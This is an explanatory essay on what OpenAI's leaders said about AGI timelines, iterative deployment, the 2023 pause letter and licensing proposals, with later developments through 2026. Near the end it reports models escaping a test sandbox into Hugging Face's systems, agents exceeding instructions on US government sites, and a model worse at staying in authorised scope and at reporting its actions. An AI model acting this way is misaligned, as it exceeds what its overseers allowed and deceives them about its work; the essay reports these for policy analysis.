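# What OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 about GPT-4, AGI and the governance it would need

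## How close to AGI OpenAI's leaders said GPT-4 was

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company founded in 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a way that benefits everyone. AGI loosely means a machine with the full range of human mental ability. Three of its founders spoke for the company in 2023: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

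At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, and binding caps limited what investors and employees could earn from it. Microsoft supplied capital and computers, and announced a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023 after investing in 2019 and 2021. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, assured legislators that Microsoft had no seat on the board and that the nonprofit would govern any AGI technology, so deciding whether a system counted as AGI would partly determine who controlled it.

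GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict the next word. It answers a request by predicting one word after another. In his testimony, Altman compared this to the auto-complete function on a phone, but on a much larger scale. GPT-4 could summarise documents and write code, and by OpenAI's measure it was 40% more likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to produce factual content.

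OpenAI's leaders made the company's main statements on AGI in 2023 between February and July. On 24 February Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on OpenAI's website for the general public. On 13 April, at an event at MIT, he responded to an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of stronger models. On 16 May he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. On 22 May Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, a set of proposals for governments and rival laboratories. On 5 July Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), published *Introducing Superalignment*, which was also a recruiting notice for machine-learning researchers.

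### Two definitions of AGI

In the February post, OpenAI defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI adopted in April 2018, had defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Brockman and Sutskever announced the for-profit arm in *The OpenAI Mission*, they used nearly the same definition as the Charter, but wrote "automated" instead of "highly autonomous". The looser description was already in use in 2018, when a reporter for The Next Web wrote in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* that OpenAI wanted to make machines smarter than people.

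A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. The Charter's definition, unlike "generally smarter", could be tested, at least in principle. An economist could weight occupations by their share of the economy and check in how many of them the machine does better than the person without someone steering it. Someone impressed by GPT-4's range might have argued that it was already smarter than most people on most written questions. It would have been much harder to argue that it outperformed humans at most paid work, and it was hardly autonomous, since it responded only when a user typed something.

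OpenAI also promised in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." None of the company's 2023 forecasts gave a probability of reaching AGI by a given date.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". In a footnote to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever wrote that they chose this word over AGI "to stress a much higher capability level", because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to prepare for the harder case. By these definitions, superintelligence cannot come before AGI, so a predicted date for superintelligence is also a latest date for AGI.

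### What they said about distance

Altman gave no date for AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that "AGI could happen soon or far in the future", that the "takeoff" from the first AGI to much stronger successors could be slow or fast, and that progress could stall. He also called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which suggests that nobody should expect an obvious moment of arrival. He did expect the final stages of the transition to go quickly, even if it started slowly.

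Altman took GPT-4 into account when he wrote in February that AGI could be "soon or far" off. OpenAI tested the model for more than six months between finishing it and releasing it in March, so he had the finished model when he wrote the post, though most of his readers did not. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March, he called GPT-4 a very early AI that people would look back on as slow and buggy.

At the Senate hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out an old line of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Altman responded to the part about jobs. He said people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", and that systems like it were good at "tasks, not jobs". But he contradicted the second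 distinction in the same answer by saying that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs". These remarks described the model available at the time.

Later Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme for AI might look like. Altman replied that he wanted licences for future systems, not for current models. Before he said "AGI", he broke off to add, "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Near the end he said the hearing had been right to spend most of its time on current risks but should also deal with more capable systems. "I'm not sure how far away that is, but maybe not super far," he said. Blumenthal, who had talked to Altman in private, agreed that the danger might be closer than many people appreciated.

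Six days after the hearing, the three founders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They distinguished such systems sharply from GPT-4 and similar models, whose risks they considered comparable to those of other internet technologies.

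Leike and Sutskever went further in July. Superintelligence "seems far off now", they wrote, but "we believe it could arrive this decade."

### Whether the statements agree

The ten-year forecast is the hardest to place because the founders described a system without calling it AGI or superintelligence. A system that beats experts in most domains would easily meet the Charter's definition of AGI, at least for desk work. The forecast opens a post about superintelligence, so the founders presumably meant something at or near that level, though they did not say so. A single system with the output of a giant corporation also sounds like more than a very good employee.

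Ten years from May 2023 is May 2033, while "this decade" runs to the end of 2029 or 2030, depending on how decades are counted. The horizon in OpenAI's publications therefore moved about three years closer in six weeks, while the system they described became, if anything, more powerful. This may reflect a change of mind or, equally, a change of authors, since only Sutskever signed both posts and neither Altman nor Brockman signed the second.

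The two forecasts are logically consistent, since if superintelligence could arrive by 2030, something weaker could arrive by 2033. Both are also consistent with Altman's "may take a long time", because all of these statements are about what is possible. A forecaster who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 20% by 2033, and 50% by 2045 could sincerely make all of them. So could a forecaster who puts the chance by 2030 at 60%, because the remaining 40% leaves room for a long wait.

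"Conceivable" and "could" commit a speaker to little more than a probability above zero. If 2030 passes without superintelligence, nobody will be able to show that Leike and Sutskever were wrong to say it could have come. "We believe it could" is perhaps slightly stronger than "it's conceivable", since people seldom announce a belief in a one-in-a-thousand possibility, but we can't infer much more than that from the words alone.

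The company's actions are somewhat better evidence. In the July post, it committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured for training and running models to making superintelligence safe. A company short of chips would hardly do this if it thought superintelligence was very unlikely. Still, the same post raised the possibility of human extinction, and someone who took that seriously might commit as much for even a 5% chance of superintelligence. The commitment rules out the view that OpenAI thought the chance was negligible, but it doesn't show how high OpenAI thought it was.

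The hearing transcript gives only limited support to a less charitable reading, that OpenAI's leaders changed how far off they said AGI was to suit their audience. Altman did describe a tool to senators worried about jobs, while the company told researchers it wanted to hire about what might arrive this decade. But he said "I'm not sure" both times he touched on timing, and he volunteered the "not super far" remark to the same senators he was supposedly reassuring. Still, someone who followed only the hearing would have expected AGI later than someone who read only the July post.

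*What experts make of OpenAI's efforts to tackle 'superintelligence'* (Capelouto, 2023) described the July announcement as centring on a prediction that AI could become smarter than humans within the next decade. This newspaper account was firmer still, because it called the claim a "prediction", though it kept the word "could". It also replaced superintelligence with the much lower standard of "smarter than humans", which was OpenAI's definition of AGI.

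### Two sceptics in 2023

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies, sat beside Altman at the hearing and disagreed with him about how close AGI was. "We're not that close to artificial general intelligence", he told the senators, despite the media hype. He expected people in twenty years to look back on the systems of 2023 as unreliable, poor at planning and limited in their reasoning. His estimate for AGI was "maybe let's say it's 50 years".

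Marcus was not firmly committed to his figure of fifty years. A moment before giving it, he had asked whether AI would take ten years or a hundred to cut the total number of jobs, and had said he didn't think anybody knew. When Blumenthal asked him about machines that improve themselves, he said that much more of this could come in two years or in twenty, and that researchers had yet to invent some of the basic paradigms. Self-improvement would speed up the arrival of AGI, so by allowing that it might be two years away, he left room for AGI to come well before fifty. He and Altman both gave wide ranges, though the middle of Marcus's was a good deal later.

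On 10 March, a few days before GPT-4 came out, Daniel Bashir replied to Altman's February post in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (Bashir, 2023). He argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and its rivals, had fundamental limitations that were important barriers to anything worth calling AGI. He also had doubts about the term, writing that "achieving AGI" can mean very different things to different people, and that loaded words without much explanation let a writer sound important while saying little. He preferred to ask what a system can perceive and act on, and how efficiently it picks up new skills.

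Both objections rest on a disagreement about scale. Altman wrote in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AGI would apparently take huge amounts of compute, and that almost no one had foreseen how far language models trained on human text would get. If that trend continued, reaching AGI would depend mostly on money and chips, and a decade was a reasonable guess. If Marcus was right that the field still lacked basic ideas, spending could not determine the date, because nobody could know when those ideas would be found. The evidence in the spring of 2023 could not settle this, since GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 but still made things up.

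### How the forecasts moved after 2023

Altman made his next well-known estimate in a September 2024 essay, writing that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two to three thousand days from then would be March 2030 to December 2032, almost exactly the period between the two 2023 forecasts.

In January 2025, Altman wrote in a blog post called "Reflections" that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as the company had traditionally understood it, and was starting to turn its attention to superintelligence. For that traditional understanding, TIME referred readers to the Charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. Altman also thought that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produce. His claim about knowing how to build AGI did not include a date, but he no longer raised the possibility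 of hitting a wall, as he had in 2023. Two weeks later, after rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly reached AGI, he told enthusiasts to expect less, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (2025).

In 2026 Brockman began to speak of AGI in the present tense. On 3 September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treated this as a claim that Astra qualifies as AGI. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quoted softer remarks. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and was now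 a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That seems a bit harsh as a description of the model, but fair as a description of the announcement. In 2023, declaring AGI would have affected who governed the technology. By September 2026, OpenAI gave up nothing by declaring it, so the announcement is weak evidence that the company had reached AGI.

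The latest statements are about what comes after AGI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and describes gaps in the proposal. Their pressing for such limits suggests they don't think superintelligence is decades away. Altman expects OpenAI's next class of models to be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a podcast of 6 December on which he said that "we are on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI drives change faster than people can follow.

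The word "eve" does not specify a date, however. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, noted that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold, and quoted Altman as finding it "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do, or how quickly. Altman has become much more confident since 2023, but his forecasts are about as hard to check as they were then.

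In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that OpenAI hoped one day to build tools that would make new discoveries, but that its current systems could not yet do so. In December 2026 he said that "even the current models are obviously capable of net new discovery", and he expected the next ones, given enough compute, to invent things that had been impossible to invent before, from new chips to perhaps nanobots. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also forecast that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. The February 2023 post had described an AGI able to speed up its own progress only as a possibility. Judging by these statements, Marcus's fifty years was a bad guess. Bashir's complaint about the word "AGI" has held up much better, since OpenAI's own president calls AGI fuzzy even as he welcomes people to the AGI era.

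## Why OpenAI preferred gradual release to a six-month pause

OpenAI's leaders did not know when AGI would arrive, so they chose to release steadily stronger models and learn from each one, a policy the company calls iterative deployment. Altman argued for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023. Within weeks, an open letter called for a six-month halt to the training of stronger models, and he rejected the proposal.

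### The argument and its critics

Altman argued that the potential benefits of AGI were so large that OpenAI did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". Few of his critics disputed this. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go catastrophically wrong, commented on a draft of the post at Altman's invitation. He agreed with the sentence, though he considered accidents a far bigger danger than misuse. Because the claim is only about stopping forever, someone can accept it and still want a pause of six months or twenty years.

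Altman then argued that a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one. If models improve in small public steps, people can try them out, governments can write rules and the economy can adjust while mistakes still do little harm. Soares doubted that release policy would much affect how sudden the transition was. He expected a sharp jump in what AI can do, and thought that releasing weak models beforehand would not smooth it out. Altman partly conceded this when he wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". He proposed that the leading laboratories coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures". That may well be right, but it seems closer to a pause than to gradual release.

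OpenAI's case rested mostly on the claim that developers learn how to make AI safe by releasing weaker systems. Altman wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan "in a vacuum". By releasing early and correcting its mistakes, a company could avoid having only "one shot to get it right". This is plausible for misuse, because millions of users will find abuses of a chatbot that no tester thought of, which the company can then block. It is less convincing for a system that could escape its developers' control, because the first system able to escape would also be the first real test of the controls. Soares thought that releasing weak models did little to help with problems that must be solved on the first try. He suggested studying the inner workings of existing models instead, and thought that if capabilities stopped advancing, alignment researchers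 would have many years of work to catch up on.

Altman gave a reply of sorts in his post when he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, so safety and capability often had to advance together. The blogger Scott Alexander reported some evidence against this in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. It came from only a few private conversations, but these were with alignment researchers, the people faster progress was supposed to help. They already had enough work to do on existing models, and would have preferred to understand those before the next generation came out. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

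Alexander also argued that the reasoning did not support what OpenAI was doing. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one model, then wait until people had adjusted and researchers had learned what they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of these, so OpenAI's policy was gradual only compared with working in secret and releasing everything at once.

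The speed was a problem even if each chatbot was harmless, because it brought dangerous systems closer. Alexander pointed to Metaculus, a forecasting site, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year. That left alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. He thought the forecasters had overreacted, and OpenAI was hardly the only cause, but it is hard to dispute that the speed brought superintelligence closer.

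Since Altman had not explained why going fast now was worth this cost, Alexander guessed at three arguments on OpenAI's behalf:

- **The race.** Suppose a careful laboratory is two years ahead of careless ones. It can use up that lead only once. If it slows down now, researchers get two more years with chatbots; if it waits until dangerous systems are close, they get two more years with the systems that matter.
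- **Compute.** If researchers find the cheap improvements in algorithms now, later progress will depend on buying huge computers, which is slow and easy to notice. If they leave those improvements undiscovered, a fairly smart AI might find them itself and improve very quickly.
- **The fire alarm.** At some point an AI will do something frightening but survivable, and governments will respond. It would be better for this to happen five years before the really dangerous systems than five months before.

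Alexander was sceptical of all three arguments. DeepMind once led but lost its lead to OpenAI, and Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. A company that loses its lead that fast cannot use it to slow down later. The arguments also depend on companies that hurry today becoming responsible when the stakes and the profits are higher.

Altman wrote that OpenAI was becoming "increasingly cautious" and promised that it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. The draft had said only "significantly change our plans". Soares found this too vague and asked Altman to spell it out. Altman added "around continuous deployment", which clarified what would change but not what would make it change. Alexander compared the post to an oil company's promise to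 do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He wanted OpenAI to publish firm triggers, like an oil company legally binding itself to change course at 1.5 degrees of warming. I think this is the best of the 2023 criticisms, because it holds even if Altman was right about everything else.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. More than 31,000 people have signed it. They called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

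The letter quotes Altman's February post in support of a pause. He had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit how fast the compute used to create new models grows. The signatories agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

The signatories quoted the sentence accurately and in full, but they asked for more than it proposed. A laboratory that passes a review can start training the next day, and a limit on the growth of compute still allows growth. The sentence supports a full stop only if one adds that no independent reviewers or agreed standards existed yet, so laboratories would have to wait while somebody created them. That was a reasonable belief in March 2023. Altman had never said how anyone would recognise the point at which these measures would be needed, so he was badly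 placed to argue that it hadn't come.

### Altman's replies

Altman responded by video link at MIT on 13 April, saying the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He had a point, because the letter contains no measure of what makes a system "more powerful" than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) uses "larger than GPT-4" instead, which is a different test. But OpenAI was partly to blame. It had not published GPT-4's size or the compute used to train it, so no outsider could have checked whether a new model was larger.

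He also said that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he told the audience. Morgan Stanley, however, had inferred from Nvidia's chip sales that training had begun, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

His third complaint was that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" with safety issues that the letter left out. He probably meant plugins, which let the model use the internet, run code and take actions for a user. The letter did omit these, because the institute had deliberately left alone systems already on the market. But this is an odd objection to a pause, since it suggests that the signatories had asked for too little. Gary Marcus took the same worry further in May, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee at a hearing that plugins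 had quickly led others to build Auto-GPT, a program with direct internet access and more power to act by itself, and that the security consequences might be drastic and hard to predict.

At the same hearing, Altman said that what mattered was audits, red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) and safety standards that a model must meet before training, "not a calendar-clock pause". He wasn't sure what everyone would do after a six-month pause ended. He expected that OpenAI would one day need to pause because it had found something it didn't understand, but said this had not happened yet.

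So Altman accepted the idea of pausing but rejected a date as the trigger. This was consistent with the February post, in which he wanted public standards for when a laboratory should stop a training run. But he never said in 2023 what finding would justify a pause. "Something we don't understand" cannot be the test. Taken literally, it would have stopped GPT-4, because even the makers of these systems don't entirely understand how they work, as Marcus had told the senators that morning.

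The pause would have harmed OpenAI little in the short run. Altman told the senators that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June he said it was "nowhere close". A pause would mainly have held back rivals trying to overtake GPT-4, such as Google, which was developing Gemini. Immediate commercial interest is therefore a weaker explanation for his refusal, although a precedent for outsiders stopping a training run could have hurt OpenAI later.

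On 30 May 2023 Altman signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it was consistent with declining the pause. The pause letter proposed a specific measure in response to a fairly broad list of worries, from propaganda to loss of control. The statement named the gravest worry and proposed no measure, so people who disagreed completely about pausing could sign it. Altman's signature showed that he was willing to treat extinction as a serious possibility in public, but not what he would do about it.

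### Triggers on paper

OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, without naming it, and released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 28 months after Altman spoke at MIT. His remarks about timing therefore hold up. But the wait for GPT-5 understates how fast OpenAI was moving, since it released several models stronger than GPT-4 in between, including its o1 and o3 reasoning models. In April 2025 the company wrote that it could develop and deploy better models "more often than ever". These smaller steps fit Altman's argument, but they leave even less time between releases than Alexander had complained about.

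OpenAI (2023) set out triggers in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published on 18 December, and credited experience with iterative deployment for improving its safety practices. The triggers were part of what OpenAI had promised in February. They came about ten weeks before 1 March 2024, the date on which Alexander had planned to check whether OpenAI had acted on those promises.

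The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI may not release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

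The definitions are fairly concrete, which makes them much better than "at some point". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. In self-improvement, one test is whether AI produces a generational advance, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

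The policy leaves OpenAI considerable leeway in two ways. First, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of the internal advisory group, though a board committee oversees the decision. Second, in line with Alexander's race argument, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it says so publicly, that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

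### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply these rules. During internal cybersecurity tests, its models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the incident. Separately, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Less than a year and a half earlier, when the framework's second version came out, a reviewer had written in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high.

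OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. In a post reproduced in SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, Altman presented this as keeping an old promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outstripped safety.

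It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework requires. Smaller training runs continued, and *Pacing our model development* stressed that it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". But the required halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical. Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations, and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

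A second halt followed in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. It had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites, in one case by posting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

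Days later OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within the scope users had authorised and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that OpenAI would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on these failings.

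This is the clearest example so far of a finding that made OpenAI withhold a model, and it differs from anything in the 2023 debate. The pause letter's signatories wanted to stop at a level of power, and the framework's thresholds also concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. It also failed by comparison with a predecessor, which is a point in favour of gradual release, because a company that moves in small steps always has a recent model to compare the new one with.

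The Hugging Face break-in counts against gradual release, or at least against relying on it. The models involved were unreleased, so the danger came before the point when OpenAI had planned to learn from the public. OpenAI now acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. The signatories of 2023 were right to target training instead of release, even if six months was arbitrary.

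Events that summer gave mixed support to Alexander's fire alarm argument. More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement in favour of slowing down, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed to share information on AI dangers. But President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had insisted its own safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Jackson praised the September decision but thought it negligent to leave such decisions to a private company whose rivals stood to gain from any delay.

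In 2023 Altman argued that society needed stronger models in order to learn from them. By September 2026 OpenAI had a different reason for pressing on. Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that month that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need to defend against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. On 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is close to the review before training that Altman had thought might be important "at some point", although a developer's own documentation is not an independent review.

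## The licences, audits and international agency OpenAI asked for

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders made several proposals about who outside the company should carry out an independent review, and these grew more ambitious between February and late May.

### From audits to an inspectorate

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI proposed that developers like itself submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and promised more detail later in the year. Altman also wanted major governments to have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", but did not say what they should do if they objected to what they saw. He left it to the most advanced developers to agree among themselves on any limit to compute growth.

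Altman went much further at the Senate hearing of 16 May, where he testified beside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senators of both parties regretted that Congress had been so late to deal with social media. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he couldn't recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

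In his written testimony, Altman suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". The "or" matters because a company that registers a model only tells the government about it, whereas a licensing agency can refuse permission. He also wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date.

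Altman dropped registration when he spoke. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence, and asked whether an agency should be able to grant AI licences and take them away. Altman agreed. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness which rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day, and Altman named three:

- a federal agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw the licence;
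- safety standards built around tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", which it must pass before release;
- audits by independent experts, who would say whether the model meets the standards.

Six days later, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI extended the idea beyond the United States. The three founders wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability may grow each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes). This body would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict how widely a developer may deploy a model. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual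 countries could then write it into law. The body would deal only with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI may say.

The agency OpenAI proposed would need powers that governments have not given the IAEA in more than sixty years. The IAEA checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, under agreements those countries have signed. It does not license reactors or restrict how they run, and its main recourse against a country that cheats is to report it to the UN Security Council.

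At the hearing Altman admitted that the idea of an international agency sounded naive. He thought it could work because few chips can train the strongest models and the United States has power over the companies that supply them. This is a fair argument about how to detect large training runs, but it gives no reason for China to accept inspectors. When Graham raised China, Altman said a world organisation wasn't necessary as long as some set of controls had global effect.

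### Who was to be exempt

Altman wanted licences only for future systems, as he had told Senator Hirono. In *Governance of superintelligence*, the founders likewise wanted to let companies and open-source projects build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. The proposals therefore would not have regulated OpenAI's or anyone else's products in 2023.

Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold based on compute, which regulators would have to change over time, perhaps lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on capability, which he thought harder to define but more accurate. Pressed for examples, he suggested a model that can influence a person's behaviour or beliefs, and one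 that could help create new biological agents.

The first example, persuasion, was a poor one, at least for someone who wanted to exempt current models. Earlier that morning Marcus had told senators about research, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If that is enough to cross the threshold, GPT-4 and weaker models had probably crossed it already. OpenAI later tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but dropped it from the second, while the biological example has held up much better.

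Another weakness of capability thresholds is that nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, so a compute threshold can govern permission to build a model, while a capability threshold is better suited to permission to release one. Altman's written testimony covered both development and release, so a law based on it would probably have needed both kinds of threshold.

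GPT-4 shows how much the choice of number matters. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that OpenAI had trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their top speed. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and 95 days is about 8.2 million seconds, so:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × (8.2 × 10^6) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of AI models, gives almost the same estimate, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about twice the European Union's threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, almost five times the estimate for GPT-4. The estimates would have to be badly wrong for GPT-4 to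 reach the American threshold, but if they were double the true figure, GPT-4 would be close to the European one.

Neither rule required developers to get a licence. The European law requires testing, incident reports and security measures. The American order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required only that developers inform the government. But the American threshold fits what Altman told Hirono, because it exempted every model then on the market, while the European one covered the model he was in Washington to discuss.

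Fixed numbers also go out of date quickly. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10^25 FLOP. It also estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model, which supports Altman's view that compute is the less accurate measure. OpenAI now uses both measures. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, on how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). By its own account, that document depends on the compute thresholds in law, whereas the company's Preparedness Framework does not.

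### Capture, uses and expertise

Senator Peter Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with an agency. Marcus answered "regulatory capture", which happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. He feared something like greenwashing, in which regulators appear to act while the rules mainly keep out small companies that can't afford to comply. Senator Josh Hawley thought agencies had worked this way for a hundred years.

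Altman had already partly answered this. He told Welch that the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and warned against burdens that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". The exemption protects start-ups that build on other companies' models or train small ones. It does less for a start-up that wants to overtake OpenAI, because it would need its first licence just as it became a serious rival. By then OpenAI would have years of experience with the agency and might have helped to write its standards.

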